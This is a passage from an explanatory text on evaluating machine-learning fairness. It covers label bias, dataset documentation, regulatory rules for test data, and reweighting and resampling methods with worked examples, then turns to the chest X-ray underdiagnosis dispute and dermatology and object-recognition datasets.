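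These results depend on the definition of a fair world. Legast and colleagues take the idea from *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024), which treats observed data as a distorted record of a world where some fairness condition holds. In the Legast study, the condition is "We're All Equal", meaning that both groups deserve the positive outcome equally often.

In the small example, someone could reject that condition and argue that only 60 boys deserved to pass. The records would then be correct, the model that copies them would be perfectly accurate, and equalising the pass rates would make it less accurate. Both accounts fit the same records, so an evaluator needs outside evidence to choose between them, such as marks from a second marker who does not know the students' sex.

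The original student data may also be unfair. Legast and colleagues left the full Portuguese dataset out of their comparison of methods because its 5.7-point gap in pass rates was too large for them to assume the data was fair. They argue that the experiments are still valid because they compare a chosen baseline with a copy that has bias added. This supports their conclusion about how biased test sets produce misleading results, but it doesn't show that the original pass rates were just.

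Experiments with planted bias have also shown that biased labels can lead evaluators to pick the wrong model. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) compared five methods of choosing which data to collect. One method had the smallest gap in accuracy between women and men when scored on the recorded labels, but the largest when scored on the quantity those labels were supposed to measure.

A composition audit counts people, so it would miss wrong labels, which can harm fairness more than missing people. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), changing the labels of a disadvantaged group in the training data harmed fairness considerably more than leaving members of the group out. Legast and colleagues similarly found that randomly removing records had little effect beyond shrinking the dataset. They therefore support keeping scarce, high-quality records from a disadvantaged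 group for testing instead of training, provided that the remaining training data are good and the two groups are alike.

The main limit of these experiments is that researchers find only the effects of the biases they thought to plant. Legast and colleagues planted one kind at a time, but real records may combine several. They also found no reliable way to work back from a biased score to the unbiased one. An evaluator can still use the technique as a stress test, for example by removing a tenth of one group's hardest cases and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

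### What dataset documentation should include

All these checks are easier when the makers of a dataset explain where it came from. Alluhaibi (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, reviewed 87 publications on fairness in diagnostic AI and scored each on ten reporting items. The average score was 4.6 out of 10, and no publication reported all ten items.

| Item | Share of publications that reported it |
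|---|---|
| Number of people or cases in each group | 83% |
| Separation of training and test data by patient, not by image | 47% |
| Uncertainty in each group's results | 44% |
| Decision threshold and how the researchers chose it | 36% |
| Where the demographic data came from | 30% |
| Results for intersectional groups | 22% |
| Fairness monitoring over time or after deployment | 8% |

Readers need to know the source of the demographic data to tell whether patients stated their own race or a receptionist guessed it. If the data are not split by patient, one person's scans can appear in both the training and the test data, which makes the system look better than it is. This overestimate may be greater for a group whose patients have more scans each.

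Reporting across the field is probably worse than these figures show, because Alluhaibi excluded 92 papers at the final stage for giving no results by group. But some of the 87 publications are reviews or methods papers, and items such as the decision threshold may not apply to those. Alluhaibi extracted the data alone, though a second assessor checked the scores.

The most detailed guidance for health data comes from STANDING Together, an international project that gathered views from more than 350 people in 58 countries. Its 29 recommendations appear in Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*. Eighteen tell the makers of a dataset what to document, and the other 11 concern its use. Among other things, the makers should state:

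- how they sampled the data, and how this could affect who is included
- which groups are missing, and why
- whether people reported their own characteristics, and whether anyone merged or changed the categories
- what share of entries are "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say"
- how much data is missing, and whether this differs between groups
- whether measurements are less accurate for some groups, as with pulse oximeters, which overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin

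If details about individuals could put them in danger, the makers should publish totals instead. Alderman and colleagues say the recommendations should prompt inquiry and not serve as a checklist. The recommendations set no minimum number of people per group and no maximum distance from a reference population, so a dataset can follow all of them and still be unsuitable for a particular test. Its users would be more likely to discover this, however, if the dataset followed them. The makers can document only what they know, and a hospital may not know which people never went there for care.

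### What the EU and the US ask of test data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system is meant to be used, and reflect the place and setting of use. Providers must check the data for biases and gaps, and a separate provision covers sensitive data.

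The Act does not quantify "sufficiently" or specify whether a representative dataset should match the makeup of the population or include every kind of person. It also applies the same wording to training and test data. Bergman and colleagues (2023) argue that datasets with different purposes need separate analyses of what kind of representation is useful. For example, a provider could reasonably train on equal numbers from each group and test on a sample with the same makeup as its users. These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates.

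Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not require developers to test clinical AI on outside data and relied on the developers' own assessments. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance recommends that developers use test data that are separate from development data and representative of the intended patients, and that they report performance by subgroup. FDA guidance is not binding, so a developer can propose a different approach, but the agency can ask for more evidence before it allows a device onto the market.

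## Weighting and resampling a test set to match a population

Evaluators who know how a test set differs from the target population can often correct for the difference without collecting new cases. They can weight the cases they have. They can also resample them, which means drawing a new test set from the old one and picking the scarce kinds of case more often. If *w* is a case's weight, and *E* is 1 when the system errs on that case and 0 when it does not, then:

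$$\text{weighted error rate} = \frac{\sum w \times E}{\sum w}$$

In an ordinary error rate, every case has a weight of 1. For a true positive rate, evaluators apply weights the same way, but only to the actual positives.

### Three ways to choose the weights

Post-stratification sorts the population into cells, such as women under 30 or men over 60. Each test case gets a weight equal to the population of its cell divided by the number of test cases in that cell. In the opening section's example, the evaluators reached too few of group B's hard cases.

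| Group B | Population | Test set | Weight | Errors in the test set | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 800 | 400 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Hard cases | 200 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 420 | | 24 | 80 |

The weighted error rate is 80 out of 1,000, or 8%, which is the true rate. Without weights it was 5.7%.

Post-stratification requires the population size of every cell, and the number of cells grows quickly as variables are added. Two sexes, five age bands and ten regions make 100 cells, many of which will be empty in a small test set. *Making online polls more accurate* (Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella, 2025) describes an alternative called raking, which needs only the population totals for each variable separately.

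Suppose a test set has 40 young women, 10 older women, 30 young men and 20 older men, and the population is half female and half young. The evaluators first weight by age, so that the 70 young people count as 50 and the 30 older people also count as 50. Women now count as 45 and men as 55, so the evaluators rescale both to 50. This moves the age totals slightly away from 50, so they repeat the two steps until both sets of totals match the population. The final weighted counts are 31 young women, 19 older women, 19 young men and 31 older men.

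Raking corrects the test set's totals for age and sex but keeps its association between the two. If the population has equal numbers in all four cells, raking would change nothing in a test set of 40 young women, 10 older women, 10 young men and 40 older men, because the totals already match. Young women and older men would still be overrepresented.

Inverse-probability weighting, which the lender could use for its approved applicants, gives each case a weight of one divided by its chance of being in the test set. For group B those chances are a half and a tenth, so the weights are again 2 and 10. Survey organisations that draw their own random samples know these chances, but evaluators who inherit a dataset have to estimate them. They usually fit a model that predicts whether a person comes from the test set or from a reference sample of the population. The model can use exact ages or incomes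 without dividing people into cells.

Resampling uses the same information as weighting. If the evaluators draw 1,000 cases with replacement and give each hard case five times the chance of an easy one, they will get about 800 easy cases and 200 hard ones. The expected error rate is 8%. But the 200 hard cases are copies of cases from the same 20 people, so software that treats all 1,000 as different people will produce a confidence interval that is far too narrow.

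### The cost in precision

Weighting usually makes an estimate less precise. In the example, each error on a hard case counts ten times, so one error more or less would move the result to 9% or 7%. The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple measure of the loss:

$$\text{effective sample size} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

For group B, the effective sample size is 1,000² divided by 3,600, or about 278. By this measure, the 420 weighted cases provide about as much information as a random sample of that size. The formula assumes that results vary equally for all kinds of case. Here, results vary more for the hard cases, which also have the largest weights, so the real figure is about 190. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 12%, nearly twice as wide as the interval without weights.

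Analysts often cap the largest weights to make results more stable, but this brings back some of the bias. If the evaluators capped the weights at 5, their estimate of group B's error rate would be 6.7%, between the uncorrected 5.7% and the true 8%.

Without overlap, weighting fails. If the test set had no hard cases, the 400 easy cases would give an error rate of 5% however the evaluators weighted them. Evaluators who raked by age and sex without knowing which cases were hard might not notice the problem, because the software would run normally and report a reasonably large effective sample size. If they know that a kind of case is missing, they can still calculate bounds on the population's error rate, which here run from 4% to 24%.

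### Weighting on the wrong variables

In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018), Mercer, Lau and Kennedy tested how well weighting works when people choose whether to join a sample. For the Pew Research Center, they collected more than 30,000 interviews from online panels and compared the answers with 24 benchmarks from US government surveys. The unweighted answers differed from the benchmarks by 8.4 percentage points on average. No weighting method reduced this below 6 points, so even the best removed only about 30% of the bias.

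The choice of variables mattered more than the choice of method. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity to the usual demographic variables reduced the average bias by another 1.4 points, while more complex methods never improved on raking by more than 0.3 points. On questions about political engagement, where the initial bias was 22.3 points, weighting on demographics alone removed 2.9 points and the fuller set removed 11.7. On questions about personal finance, the added variables made the estimates slightly worse.

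With raking on all the variables, going from 2,000 interviews to 8,000 reduced the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average bias stayed at 6.3 points.

The most useful variables for weighting or resampling a fairness test set are those that affect both who is in the set and where the system fails. Often these variables are not demographic.

### The chest X-ray dispute

Researchers who agree on the data can disagree about whether to adjust it. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on three public X-ray collections and on all three combined, 707,626 images in total. They studied the label "no finding", which means an image has none of the listed disease labels. The false positive rate for this label is the share of images from ill patients that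 the model marks as healthy. They call it the underdiagnosis rate because a hospital that used the model to decide whom doctors see first would give these patients low priority.

In the Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. Women and younger patients also had higher rates in CheXpert, the Stanford collection. The third collection came from a research hospital that admits only patients whose illnesses it is studying, and there the rate was highest for men and for people over 80.

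The groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis, meaning fewer healthy patients marked as ill. If the models were just less accurate for some groups, they would make more errors of both kinds. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues therefore concluded that the models selectively underdiagnosed patients whom the health system already served badly. However, the data included race only for patients admitted to intensive care, so the results by race exclude about 100,000 X-rays of other patients.

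Two letters in response appeared in 2022. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, called for adjusting for other differences between the groups that could produce the gap. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, pointed to age and prevalence. In CheXpert, "no finding" applied to 7% of white women and 9% of Black women over 40, but to 15% of white women and 21% of Black women under 40.

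Such differences can create a gap between races even if the model treats patients of the same age alike. Suppose it wrongly clears 10% of ill patients over 40 and 30% of ill patients under 40, whatever their race. If 20% of ill white patients and 40% of ill Black patients are under 40, the underdiagnosis rate is 14% for white patients and 18% for Black patients.

Age could also explain why the two kinds of error moved in opposite directions. Neural networks can estimate a patient's age from an X-ray. A model that has learned that young patients are usually healthy may be biased towards "no finding" for all of them. With a single threshold for all patients, it will then miss more illness among young patients and raise fewer false alarms.

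Bernhardt and colleagues also objected that the test labels came from the same records as the training labels. If doctors had missed more illness in Black patients, a model that copied their mistakes could look fairer than one that found the missed illnesses, as with the biased student records. This possibility makes the test hard to interpret, but it does not by itself explain the reported result. A model that correctly found illness in Black patients recorded as healthy would appear to overdiagnose them, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found underdiagnosis.

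The labels were also unreliable because software had extracted them from radiologists' reports. When researchers checked the CheXpert software against radiologists' own labels, it scored as low as 0.76 for "no finding", where 1 is perfect.

The two sides also disagreed about remedies. Bernhardt and colleagues wrote that developers could correct for differences in age and prevalence by reweighting the data or adjusting the thresholds, but would have to relabel the images to fix wrong labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued against a separate threshold for each group. Small intersectional groups have too few patients to set one reliably, the number of thresholds multiplies with each added attribute, and people do not always report their race consistently.

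The original team replied the same year. According to *Diagnosis*, a news item in The Pathologist (Lee, 2022), they accepted several of the critics' points, including those about prevalence, biased training data and automatic labelling. But they maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before hospitals use such models.

### What resampling changed

The critics, Glocker, Jones and colleagues, then tested their explanation in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). They trained similar networks and set each threshold so that the overall false positive rate was 20%. In CheXpert, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than white and Asian patients. In MIMIC-CXR, 38% of images of Black patients were labelled "no finding", compared with 29% of images of white patients. Glocker and colleagues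 resampled the test sets so that each racial group had the same number of images, a similar mix of ages and the same prevalence.

| Label and measure | Collection | Original, white / Black | Resampled, white / Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding", false positive rate | CheXpert | 20% / 23% | 20% / 20% |
| "No finding", false positive rate | MIMIC-CXR | 19% / 25% | 20% / 21% |
| Fluid around the lungs, true positive rate | CheXpert | 77% / 71% | 78% / 72% |
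| Fluid around the lungs, true positive rate | MIMIC-CXR | 84% / 79% | 85% / 80% |
| Fluid around the lungs, false positive rate | CheXpert | 21% / 16% | 21% / 18% |
| Fluid around the lungs, false positive rate | MIMIC-CXR | 22% / 15% | 22% / 16% |

After resampling, the 3-point gap for "no finding" disappeared in CheXpert, and the 6-point gap in MIMIC-CXR fell to 1 point. For fluid around the lungs, the gap in false positive rates narrowed, but the gap in true positive rates stayed at 6 points in CheXpert and 5 in MIMIC-CXR. The CheXpert model still missed the fluid in 28% of affected images of Black patients and 22% of affected images of white patients, so the original concern about underdiagnosis still applied to this condition.

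The remaining gaps may have different causes in the two collections. Glocker and colleagues subtracted the false positive rate from the true positive rate to measure how well a model separates ill patients from healthy ones. In the resampled CheXpert data, the result was 0.54 for Black patients and 0.57 for white patients, so the model was somewhat worse for Black patients. In MIMIC-CXR, it was 0.64 for Black patients and 0.63 for white patients, so the model did about equally well for both groups, and the gap came from applying the same threshold to both.

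Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other hospital's images, and the gaps stayed nearly the same. The false positive rate for "no finding" among Black patients in MIMIC-CXR was 25% whichever dataset the model was trained on. The researchers take this as a sign that the make-up of the test sets caused the gaps. But the same software labelled both datasets, so both models could have learned the same mistakes.

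The resampled figures are also less certain than they look. In the original CheXpert test set, the true positive rate for "no finding" among Black patients was 84% (confidence interval 80% to 88%), based on 312 images. After resampling, it was 81% (80% to 82%). An interval that narrow would require several thousand different images, but resampling adds no new patients. The study also balanced race, age and prevalence together, so it does not show which of them closed the gap.

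Large gaps can remain after resampling. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, applied the same procedure to models built on a larger network, which its developers had trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Compared with the average across groups, performance on "no finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women, and performance on fluid around the lungs was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. These gaps were larger than those of an ordinary model trained only on CheXpert.

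Researchers still publish unadjusted gaps. In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reported a gap of around 20 points between a newer model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and for women aged 18 to 40. Illness is much more common at 80 than at 30, so this figure does not show how much of the gap would remain if both groups had the same prevalence.

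### Why the best possible predictor can perform unequally

Glocker and colleagues chose to control for age and prevalence. Pfohl and colleagues work out more generally which differences between groups can explain a gap. They start with the best possible predictor, which gives each person the exact probability of the outcome given the available information. This predictor might, for example, mark everyone with a risk above 50% as positive.

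| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk for half of the group | 10% | 40% |
| Risk for the other half | 90% | 60% |
| Prevalence | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

The groups have the same prevalence and every risk estimate is correct, yet the predictor does much worse on group B, whose members are all borderline cases. No other predictor could give more accurate risks from the same information. A lower threshold for B would raise its true positive rate, but also its false positive rate.

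This does not excuse every gap, because developers choose what information a model receives. If a better blood test would separate the members of B who will fall ill from those who will not, the developers could reduce the gap by giving the model its results.

### Comparing a group with a weighted population

To find out whether a particular difference explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues choose a control variable, such as age. They then weight the whole population to have the same mix of ages as the group, and compare the two error rates:

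$$\text{difference for group } a = \text{error rate in } a - \frac{\sum P(a \mid V) \times E}{\sum P(a \mid V)}$$

*V* is the control variable, and the weight *P(a | V)* is the probability that someone with that value of *V* belongs to group *a*.

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each. In both groups the system errs on 5% of younger people and 20% of older people, but A has 200 older people and B has 600, so the error rates are 8% for A and 14% for B. The combined population can be weighted to match B's age mix. Each older person gets a weight of 0.75, because 600 of the 800 older people belong to B, and each younger person gets a weight of one third, because 400 of the 1,200 younger people do. The weighted population is 60% older people and has an error rate of 14%, the same as B, so age explains the whole gap.

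The comparison can make a remaining difference look small. If the system erred on 30% of B's older people, B's error rate would be 20% and the weighted population's would be 18.5%, only 1.5 points lower. If the evaluators instead weighted only group A to match B's ages, A's error rate would be 14%, 6 points lower than B's. The first difference is smaller because most older people in the population belong to B, so the method largely compares B with itself.

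Pfohl and colleagues accept this because their weights are probabilities and can never exceed 1. Weighting one group to match another requires dividing by a probability, which can produce very large weights when a kind of person is rare in one of the groups. They also describe the option of comparing two groups only where both have enough people.

The choice of control variable determines what the comparison can reveal. Pfohl and colleagues consider three.

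| Control variable | It accounts for the whole gap if |
|---|---|
| Recorded characteristics | People with the same characteristics have the same risk in every group, and the model gives them the same score |
| Outcome | People with the same outcome have the same mix of characteristics in every group, and the model does not use group membership |
| The model's score | The same score means the same risk in every group |

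The best possible predictor that knows each person's group always meets the condition for scores. In the example with true positive rates of 90% and 60%, controlling for the score would therefore leave no difference between the groups, although members of B would still receive far more wrong decisions.

Controlling for characteristics becomes uninformative when those characteristics reveal the group. If everyone who resembles a member of B is a member of B, the weighted population is B, and the difference is zero whatever the system does. Neural networks can recognise a patient's race from an X-ray, so an evaluator who controlled for everything in the image could attribute almost any racial gap to differences in the images.

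### Which kinds of selection do no lasting harm

Pfohl and colleagues also consider data that leave some people out. They work out whether the risk estimates of the best possible model for the selected data still hold in the target population, assuming the model uses people's characteristics and group.

| Selection depends on | Risk estimates in the target population |
|---|---|
| Characteristics, group or both | Correct for every group |
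| Outcome only | Wrong, but the same score still means the same risk in every group |
| Outcome together with characteristics or group | Can be wrong by different amounts for different groups |

Suppose a dataset includes everyone who had the outcome but only half of those who did not. Someone with a true risk of 20% will appear to have a risk of 33%, whether they are in group A or group B. If the dataset instead leaves out half of the people without the outcome in group A and half of the people with the outcome in group B, a true risk of 20% will appear as 33% in A and 11% in B.

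A test set can give the wrong error rates even when the model's risk estimates are correct. If selection into the test set depends only on age, the risk estimates still hold for the whole population, but a test set with too few older people will give the wrong true and false positive rates. Evaluators can correct these rates by weighting for age, as long as people of every age in the population had some chance of being selected.

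For a model that does not use group membership, selection by characteristics or group is harmless in this sense only if people with the same characteristics have the same risk in every group.

### Two tests on census data

Pfohl and colleagues tried the weighted comparison on the Folktables tasks for income and public health insurance, using California records. In the income data, 50% of white people and 20% of Hispanic people earned more than $50,000. In the insurance data, 51% of Black people and 29% of Asian people had public insurance.

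For predictions of income, characteristics such as occupation, education and working hours explained much of the difference in performance between groups, and adding race as an input improved the predictions only a little. For predictions of public insurance, the characteristics generally did not explain the differences, and adding race improved the predictions for nearly every group. People with the same recorded characteristics therefore probably differed by race in their chances of having public insurance, perhaps because of something the survey did not record.

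On the income task, the model's scores had a different meaning for one group than for the rest of the population. The group combined Native Americans, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, and made up about 1% of the data. Adding race to the shared model did not remove the difference, but training a separate model for the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted the group poorly because the group was so small.

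As is usual with Folktables, the researchers did not use the survey's own weights, so their results may not describe California as a whole.

### How an adjustment can excuse a bad model

Pfohl and colleagues warn that their comparison cannot always distinguish an unavoidable gap from one caused by poor modelling. Suppose a lender's training data included few part-time workers, and its model errs on 40% of part-time workers and 10% of full-time workers in both group A and group B. If 10% of A and 50% of B work part-time, the error rates are 13% for A and 25% for B. Controlling for working hours removes this difference, even though the lender could reduce B's error rate by collecting more data on part-time workers.

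A useless model that approves applicants at random could still show no difference between groups once evaluators control for applicants' characteristics, because it treats people with the same characteristics alike. Controlling for the score has a similar weakness, since a score can correspond to the same risk in every group even when the model leaves out information that would have helped one of them. Evaluators should therefore look for a better model before they call an explained gap unavoidable. In the lender's case, they could train a new model on data from more part-time workers and see whether the error rate for them falls.

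### Which differences to adjust for

Before resampling, the model marked 25% of the images of ill Black patients in MIMIC-CXR as healthy, compared with 19% for ill white patients. If the labels are right, the hospital's patients would face those error rates. When the groups were resampled to have the same ages and prevalence, the rates were 21% and 20%. These rates better show whether the model treats similar patients differently, but resampling does not reduce the number of ill Black patients the model would miss.

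Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues originally argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even when prevalence differs. If a model misses a larger share of ill Black patients because illness is less common among them, the patients it misses are still at a disadvantage. Someone who agrees could accept every number in Glocker and colleagues' resampling study and still object to using the model.

Adjusting for prevalence is easiest to defend when the difference in prevalence between groups has nothing to do with unequal treatment. Black patients in MIMIC-CXR may have had more "no finding" images because they were younger. But if doctors missed more of their illnesses, part of the difference is a result of worse care. Matching the prevalence of white patients would then give less weight to the images labelled "no finding", where the missed illnesses are, and remove some of the evidence of the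 problem the test was meant to find.

In the income task, occupation and working hours may explain why a model performs differently for two racial groups, but discrimination may have influenced who got which job. An evaluator who adjusts for occupation treats any effects of that discrimination as neutral facts about the groups.

Evaluators can publish the gap before and after adjustment and give a reason for each variable they adjusted for. They should choose these variables before they see the results, since they could otherwise keep adding variables until the gap disappeared. For X-rays, they could also ask radiologists who do not know the patients' race to relabel a sample of the images. If the difference in prevalence shrinks under the new labels, the evaluators should not adjust for the original difference.

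## Collecting or generating the missing cases

Group B's test set had no hard cases, so weighting could not correct the group's error rate, and the evaluators knew only that the rate was between 4% and 24%. Suppose they recruit 100 people with hard cases, and the system errs on 20 of them. Weighting these results together with those from the 400 easy cases gives an estimated error rate of 8% for group B, with a confidence interval from about 6% to 10%.

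People added to a test dataset have to be typical of those who were missing, and every way of finding them has its own sampling frame. Research on skin disease is a good example because several teams have tried to fill the same gap in different ways.

### What public skin collections lacked

In *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021) looked for public image collections that developers could use to build skin-cancer programs. They found 21 open collections with 106,950 images. Only 2,436 images came with information about Fitzpatrick skin type, and of those, ten showed type V and one showed type VI, the darkest. With a single type VI image, the error rate for that group could only be 0% or 100%, however much weight an evaluator gave the image. None of the collections that named their country came from Africa.

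In *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) merged 29 public collections into a single dataset of 1,135,082 images. They estimate that skin types V and VI make up 5.8% of the images but 43.8% of dermatology patients worldwide, and that children make up 3.0% of the images but 31.2% of patients. These figures are rough because a model inferred the skin type for nearly all the images.

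A share of 5.8% would still be about 66,000 images, which may be enough to weight, but the range of diseases shown on dark skin has hardly grown in years. Weighting these images up to a 43.8% share doesn't add diseases that nobody has photographed on dark skin. Gröger and colleagues also found that some collections overlap heavily, so a developer who tests on a second collection may be reusing much of the first.

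### Biopsied lesions from Stanford

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, built the Diverse Dermatology Images dataset to compare light and dark skin directly. They drew on lesions that doctors at Stanford's clinics had biopsied between 2010 and 2020. They started with Black, Hispanic and Latino patients and selected lesions on skin of types V and VI. For each one, they looked for a lesion on type I or II skin with the same diagnosis, from a patient of the same sex and similar age, biopsied within the same three years. If they found no exact match, they accepted a close one.

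They then tested three existing classifiers. The table gives ranking scores for telling malignant lesions from benign ones, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Classifier | Its original test data | Stanford, light skin | Stanford, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The published rates imply that ModelDerm found 20 of the 49 cancers on light skin and 6 of the 48 on dark skin, and that DeepDerm found 34 and 11, respectively.

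Most of the fall in ranking scores also occurred on light skin, so skin tone cannot be the main cause. Doctors seldom biopsy plainly harmless moles, so the cases in a biopsy archive are harder than those in ordinary practice, and this archive also included many uncommon diseases. On common diseases alone, ModelDerm's overall score rose to 0.74 and it no longer did worse on dark skin, though the other two models still did.

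Further training on the Stanford images closed the gap for the two classifiers that Daneshjou and colleagues could modify. DeepDerm then scored 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM10000 model scored 0.74 and 0.77. All the images came from the same clinics, so the gap might reappear elsewhere. Such images are also scarce, and any that developers use for training are no longer useful for testing.

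The biopsies gave the test set reliable labels. When three dermatologists judged the photographs, they identified 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin by majority vote. A test set labelled this way would record a larger share of cancers as harmless on dark skin than on light skin.

The Stanford set contains too few cancers on dark skin to measure a true positive rate of around 70% to within 5 points. An evaluator would need about 320, nearly seven times as many as it has.

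### Retests in 2025 and 2026

*Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Stanford photographs, asking each for the three most likely diagnoses. An answer earned 3 points if the right diagnosis was listed first, 2 if second, 1 if third and 0 if absent. For cancers, ChatGPT averaged 1.37 on light skin and 0.69 on dark skin, while Gemini averaged 2.10 and 0.65. Gemini did better overall, but no better than ChatGPT on cancers in dark skin. Telling the models the patient's skin type did not significantly improve their answers.

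*Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) found no such decline. The study used 92 lesions from each of five skin-tone groups in MILK10K, another collection with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. Given only magnified images, GPT-5.2 recognised 79% of the malignant lesions in the darkest group and 48% in the lightest.

This is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it looks. GPT-5.2 correctly told malignant from benign only 56% of the time on a set that was half malignant, which is barely better than chance, so its accuracy had little room to fall for any group. MILK10K also has just six lesions in its darkest skin-tone class, which Frederickson and colleagues merged with the next one, so their "darkest" group is mostly people one step lighter.

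The average gap across many studies is smaller than the one at Stanford. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, found that the ranking score was 0.07 lower on darker skin, compared with 0.09 to 0.15 lower for the three classifiers above. Designing for fairness has not eliminated the gap. SkinGPT-R1, a model built to work across skin types, reached 41.4% in its worst skin-type group on one standard benchmark, according to *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025).

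### Recruiting through search advertisements

Biopsy archives leave out people who never saw a specialist. To find such people, Google showed ads to American adults who searched on their phones for any of 3,000 terms, such as "rash pictures". *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting dataset, SCIN, which has 10,408 images from 5,033 contributions.

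SCIN adds kinds of skin disease that are scarce in the Stanford set. Growths such as moles and tumours make up about 93% of the Stanford set but around 5% of SCIN, which consists mostly of rashes, infections and allergic reactions. Of the SCIN contributors who said how long they had had the problem, more than half said less than a week.

Of 656,674 people who saw an advertisement, 13.7% clicked on it and 0.9% sent in pictures. Older people were more likely to click but less likely to finish. On average, 21% of people aged 18 to 24 who clicked made a submission, compared with 9% of those over 65. Two-thirds of the contributors who gave their sex were women.

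The measured share of dark skin in SCIN varies with who labels it. Among contributors who described their own skin type, 6.6% chose Fitzpatrick type VI, the darkest, but dermatologists looking at the photographs assigned that type to only 0.6%. On the ten-tone Monk scale, labellers in the United States put 0.6% of contributions in the three darkest tones, and labellers in India put 1.2%. Critics of the Fitzpatrick scale object that it divides light skin more finely than dark. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, found that the way developers group Fitzpatrick categories affects lesion classifiers, and they recommend a different scale.

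SCIN has very few people with the darkest skin by any of these counts except the contributors' own, but it can still reveal a gap across the wider range of skin tones. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025) reports that SkinGPT-4's results differed by 0.10 to 0.15 between the lightest and darkest tones in 300 SCIN cases that dermatologists reviewed.

SCIN's diagnoses are also less certain than biopsy results. Dermatologists could diagnose 93% of submissions when three of them reviewed each case with full information from the contributor, but only 59% when one reviewed it with no information. If contributors from one group answer fewer questions, more of their cases will lack a usable diagnosis.

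### Collecting where the patients are

For *PASSION for Dermatology*, Gottfrois, Gröger and colleagues (2024) worked with dermatologists in Madagascar, Guinea, Malawi and Tanzania. From 2020 to 2023, these doctors used ordinary phones to photograph 1,653 patients, whom they diagnosed in person. Nearly all the cases are eczema, fungal infections or scabies, which are common in African children and rare in the older collections.

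A classifier trained on these images did about equally well on each skin type present, with average accuracy across the diseases between 66% and 73%. Collection area and patient age affected accuracy more. Training on two of the three collection areas instead of all three, with the same number of images, lowered accuracy from 68% to 61%. A model trained only on patients over 16 reached 43%, compared with 68% for one trained on all ages.

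PASSION contains almost no cancers and no skin lighter than type III, so it cannot be used on its own to compare light and dark skin. If an evaluator added light-skinned patients from a Swiss hospital, skin tone would vary with country, camera and clinic, much like the problem Buolamwini and Gebru had with their parliaments. Only 23 of PASSION's patients came from Tanzania.

### Household objects around the world

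A program that names objects in photographs can fail for a group of people even when no faces are shown, if their homes contain unfamiliar objects. Dollar Street addresses this gap with pictures of homes across income levels, taken by professional and volunteer photographers. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) reports that the collection has 38,479 images from households in 63 countries, living on between $27 and $19,671 a month after adjusting for local prices.

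Better models are still more accurate on images from rich homes than on those from poor homes. On a sample of 1,600 Dollar Street images, *STAMP* (2026) found that stronger models raised accuracy by the same proportion in every income group, so richer groups gained more percentage points. For example, if accuracy rises by half in both groups, from 40% to 60% for rich homes and from 20% to 30% for poor ones, the gap grows from 20 to 30 percentage points.

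For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) set out to balance their images by region. They paid more than 4,500 people to photograph 40 kinds of object and collected 61,940 images, spread roughly evenly over six regions. CLIP named 85.8% of the objects correctly in Europe and 78.7% in Africa. The gaps were much larger for some objects. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia, and over 88% of fences in Europe but 60% in Africa. Because CLIP dates from 2021, these figures can help researchers decide where to look for failures in newer models, but they don't measure how often those models fail.

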